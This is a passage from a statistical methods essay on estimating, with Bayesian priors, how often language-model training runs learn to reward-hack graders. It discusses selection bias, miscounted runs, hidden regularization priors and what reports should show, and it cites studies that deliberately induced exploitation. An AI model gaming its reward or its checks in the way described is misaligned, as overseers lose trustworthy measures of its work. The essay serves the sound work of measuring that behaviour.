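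This bias makes the estimate more pessimistic, but it also makes useless countermeasures look effective. If a countermeasure does nothing and p stays at 0.20, three runs will all be clean about half the time. A researcher who expected a rate of 0.47 would take three clean runs as a sign of success.

A researcher who knows the publication rule can correct for it by dividing the likelihood by the chance of at least one hack. For a published count of 1 of 3, the likelihood becomes proportional to

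$$\frac{p(1-p)^2}{1-(1-p)^3}=\frac{(1-p)^2}{3-3p+p^2}.$$

With a uniform prior, this correction lowers the posterior mean for that environment from 0.40 to 0.30. The corrected likelihood is highest at p = 0 because one hack is the smallest count that could have been published. In practice nobody knows the exact publication rule, so the correction mainly shows how large the bias could be.

Some collections are openly selective. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 environments taken from popular benchmarks because they are demonstrably hackable. That suits a dataset of hacks, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often environments are hackable.

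EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the kind of result that usually goes unreported. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and added hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. It trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the feedback, the mix of exploits and the hyperparameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the running case, by contrast, all three unprotected runs of a smaller Qwen 3 model hacked within 200 steps.

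The post doesn't give the number of runs, so a researcher can't add them to a prior as k of n. They could still change the estimate a lot. With a uniform prior, the running case's 3 of 3 gives an estimate of 0.80. If there were ten clean runs, counting them at full weight would lower that to 0.27.

When a model does not learn to hack, researchers often change the set-up until one does. *Investigating reward hacking* ends with a plan to switch to another model family, GPT-OSS. In a later release, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, EleutherAI first trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about exploiting these graders. With GRPO, the model reached near-total exploitation within tens of steps when a large share of the training problems allowed the exploits it favoured, but not when that share was smaller. EleutherAI warns that it induced the behaviour deliberately and makes no claim about Qwen3-8B as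 shipped. A prior based on the altered model's runs would leave out the earlier attempts with the original.

Lyu and colleagues also had to plant patterns to induce the behaviour, but they report control runs without planted patterns, none of which ended in exploitation. This lets readers see that the planted runs are a poor source for a prior on an unmodified model.

A list of sources in which every environment has at least one hack should raise suspicion. Under a Beta(1, 4) prior, if ten environments were chosen without regard to outcome and each was run three times, the chance that all ten would contain a hack is about 2 in 10,000. The researcher should ask the source teams how many environments they abandoned, and should discount the published runs heavily if nobody knows.

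### Counting responses or checkpoints as runs

A prior's strength should come from the number of training runs behind it. Suppose a lab made one clean run in a related environment and tested the model at 20 checkpoints. Updating a uniform prior on that run gives Beta(1, 2), but a researcher who counts each checkpoint as a run gets Beta(1, 21). After three clean runs in the new environment, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an exploit is 0.45 with the first prior and 0.12 with the second.

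Counting responses instead of runs is worse. If the prior counted all 51,200 responses of a clean run as separate trials, hacks in all of the next three runs would raise the estimate of p only to about 0.00008.

The same mistake can arise from borrowing counts from a published analysis that uses a finer unit for a good reason. Lyu and colleagues wanted to know which patterns a policy exploits, so they plotted 462 run-pattern pairs, 14 of which showed exploitation. A prior based on 14 of 462 would have a mean of 0.03, while one based on the 12 of 33 runs that showed exploitation in the same data would have a mean of 0.37. Lyu and colleagues avoid this error in their own intervals by resampling whole runs.

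A reader can catch the problem by comparing the prior sample size, a + b, with the number of source runs. Not counting the one or two imaginary runs of the starting prior, a + b should never exceed the number of trained models, and after discounting it should usually be much smaller.

### Counting pilot runs twice

Labs often make a few pilot runs to check that a recipe works. Suppose two pilots are clean and the researcher updates the uniform prior to Beta(1, 3). Three more runs are clean, and the researcher reports the total as 0 of 5. Updating Beta(1, 3) with all five runs gives Beta(1, 8) and an upper bound of 0.31. The correct posterior is Beta(1, 6), with an upper bound of 0.39, because each pilot should count once. Counting the pilots twice is equivalent to using a power prior with a discount of 2, when the largest defensible value is 1.

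O'Rourke met a similar problem outside machine learning. He worked with a panel of social workers, lawyers and judges on an index to predict whether a court would find child neglect. The panel revised the index by scoring and arguing over invented cases. In projects of this kind, some analysts then refitted the index to the panel's scores. O'Rourke opposed this as a double use of data, because the experts had already used those scores to revise the index. He now wonders about a partial revision that raises the likelihood to a fractional power, as a power prior does to discount source runs.

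Another problem arises when a lab uses pilots to choose a recipe. If it tries five nearly identical variants once each and every variant has p = 0.5, the chance that at least one run is clean is 97%. The lab might keep that variant and count its pilot as 0 hacks in 1 run. But because the variants barely differ, all five pilots are evidence about the same p, including the ones that hacked. A reader can catch both errors by comparing the number of runs in the prior and the data with the number the lab launched.

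### A prior hidden in a fitting procedure

A researcher can use an informative prior without ever writing one down. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, describes such a case in its own work. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For a task of length t, the probability of success is

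$$\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where h is the time horizon and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a parameter small. Instead of the log-likelihood ℓ, the procedure maximised Cℓ − β², with C set to 10. Dividing by C doesn't move the maximum, so this is the same as maximising ℓ − β²/C, or, after taking exponentials, the likelihood multiplied by

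$$e^{-\beta^2/C}.$$

This factor has the shape of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance C/2. The penalised fit therefore finds the peak of a posterior whose prior gives β a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the slope β were zero, task length would make no difference to success.

The prior made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed on most of the available tasks, so their time horizon lies near the edge of the data, where a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, its time horizon is nine hours with a slope of 1 and about eleven and a half hours with a slope of 0.9. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

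METR concluded that pulling the slope towards zero was not well motivated. Pulling it towards the average slope of all the models improved predictions for tasks outside the fit, and a single shared slope predicted best. So an informative prior centred on evidence from other models could have helped. The error was modest compared with the uncertainty METR already reported, which is often a factor of two in each direction.

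The same kind of penalty matters much more with a handful of runs. Suppose a researcher fits the running case's 3 of 3 and 0 of 3 with a logistic model in which the log-odds of a hack are θ without the probe penalty and −θ with it. Maximising Cℓ − θ² gives:

| Setting of C | Estimated p without the probe penalty | Estimated p with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

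Every row uses the same counts. METR fixed its error by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible in a fit to about 230 tasks. With six training runs, the same setting behaves like a Haldane prior and gives near certainty.

A reader can detect a hidden prior by applying the estimation procedure to a count in which every run had the same result. If 0 of 3 runs find the exploit, unregularized maximum likelihood estimates p as 0, so any other answer means that something besides the runs affected the estimate. The adjustment is harmless if the report states it. Lyu and colleagues, for example, say that they applied Jeffreys smoothing when they measured how often a policy produces each pattern.

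### Are priors easier to rig than other choices?

Bayesian statisticians often reply that priors get more suspicion than they deserve. Every analysis depends on assumptions, even one with no stated prior, and a researcher who wants a particular answer has many ways to get it. An informative prior at least appears in the methods section, where anyone can ask what evidence supports it.

Choices other than the prior can change the result just as much. In the running example, stopping at step 70, before the runs found the loophole, would probably have turned 3 of 3 hacked runs into 0 of 3. A lab could also train six runs and report only three. If p is 0.5, there is a 66% chance that at least three of the six are clean. The rule for what counts as finding an exploit is just as flexible. In a later study of early warning signs, EleutherAI counted an exploit as having emerged if the model used it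 in more than 10% of responses, and said it had chosen this threshold arbitrarily and tried no others. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the researcher tried several thresholds and kept the most convenient.

More runs don't fix a bad event rule. If the rule misses half of the hacked runs, it will still miss half after 100 runs.

An informative prior is harder to check when it is hidden in a fitting procedure. Even a printed prior can rest on private runs that readers can't inspect, or on published runs that are unrepresentative because of selection. With only three runs, a prior worth 20 runs can dominate the result, whereas changing the rule for what counts as an exploit matters only if some runs are borderline.

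Priors don't seem uniquely easy to rig, but that doesn't mean they need less scrutiny, since a dishonest researcher can combine a favourable prior with a favourable rule for what counts as an exploit. A reader who has the counts can replace the prior in a minute, but needs the logs to change that rule or the training length, and can't recover an unreported run at all.

### What a report should show

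A report on the per-run exploit probability should give:

- The raw count, k of n, including every run the lab launched and the reason for excluding any of them.
- The recipe, the number of steps, and the rule for counting a run as hacked, including how it treats collapsed runs.
- The main prior as a pair of numbers, a and b, with the runs or judgement behind them and the date on which the researcher fixed them.
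- The posterior mean and upper bound under the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior, an optimistic prior and a sceptical one.
- The tipping point, meaning the weakest prior that would support the main claim.
- The outcome and onset step of each run, with links to the logs if possible.

Fixing a prior in advance takes little effort. Before ten of their runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded which pattern they expected each policy to exploit first. They were right in nine, and because they had written the predictions down, the miss is visible too. A prior could be recorded the same way, in a dated file in the project's repository.

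The optimistic and sceptical priors should represent views that people hold. An optimist might base a prior on clean runs in related environments, while a sceptic might assume that a countermeasure does nothing and base a prior on the runs without it. Inventing a sceptical prior that is too mild makes the result look more robust than it is.

Deng and colleagues set the onset step of runs that never hack to the last training step so that they can evaluate predictions. In a report, this would make a clean run look like one that began hacking at the end, so the two should have different labels.

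### A sample paragraph for 0 of 5

Suppose a lab repeats the probe-penalty recipe of the running case for five new runs and none hacks. The lab has 18 earlier clean runs with the same penalty on other problem sets. Its report might read:

> None of the five runs found the exploit (0 of 5). Each run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on the same 992 programming problems, with a reward penalty triggered by the probe. The runs differed only in their random seed, and the lab launched no others. A run counts as hacked if hacking responses outnumber correct ones in any training step, or if the run collapses. The lab chose the uniform prior for its main analysis before the first run. Under that prior, the chance that the next run hacks is 14%, and the 95% upper bound on the hacking probability p is 0.39. The Jeffreys prior gives 8% and 0.31. An optimistic prior, Beta(1, 19), with full weight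 on the 18 earlier clean runs, gives 4% and 0.12. A sceptical prior, Beta(4, 1), gives 40% and 0.66. It is based on the three unpenalised runs, all of which hacked, and on the assumption that the penalty has no effect. To claim with 95% probability that p is below 0.2, a reader would need a prior of at least Beta(1, 8.4), which adds about seven clean runs to the uniform prior. These estimates apply only to this model, loophole and training length. The logs give the hacking rate at every step.

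A reader who disagrees with all four priors can update their own prior with the five clean runs. Someone who starts from Beta(2, 8), for example, gets Beta(2, 13), with a mean of 0.13 and an upper bound of 0.30. If the lab had published only its optimistic result, "p is below 0.12 with 95% probability", the reader could not have done this.
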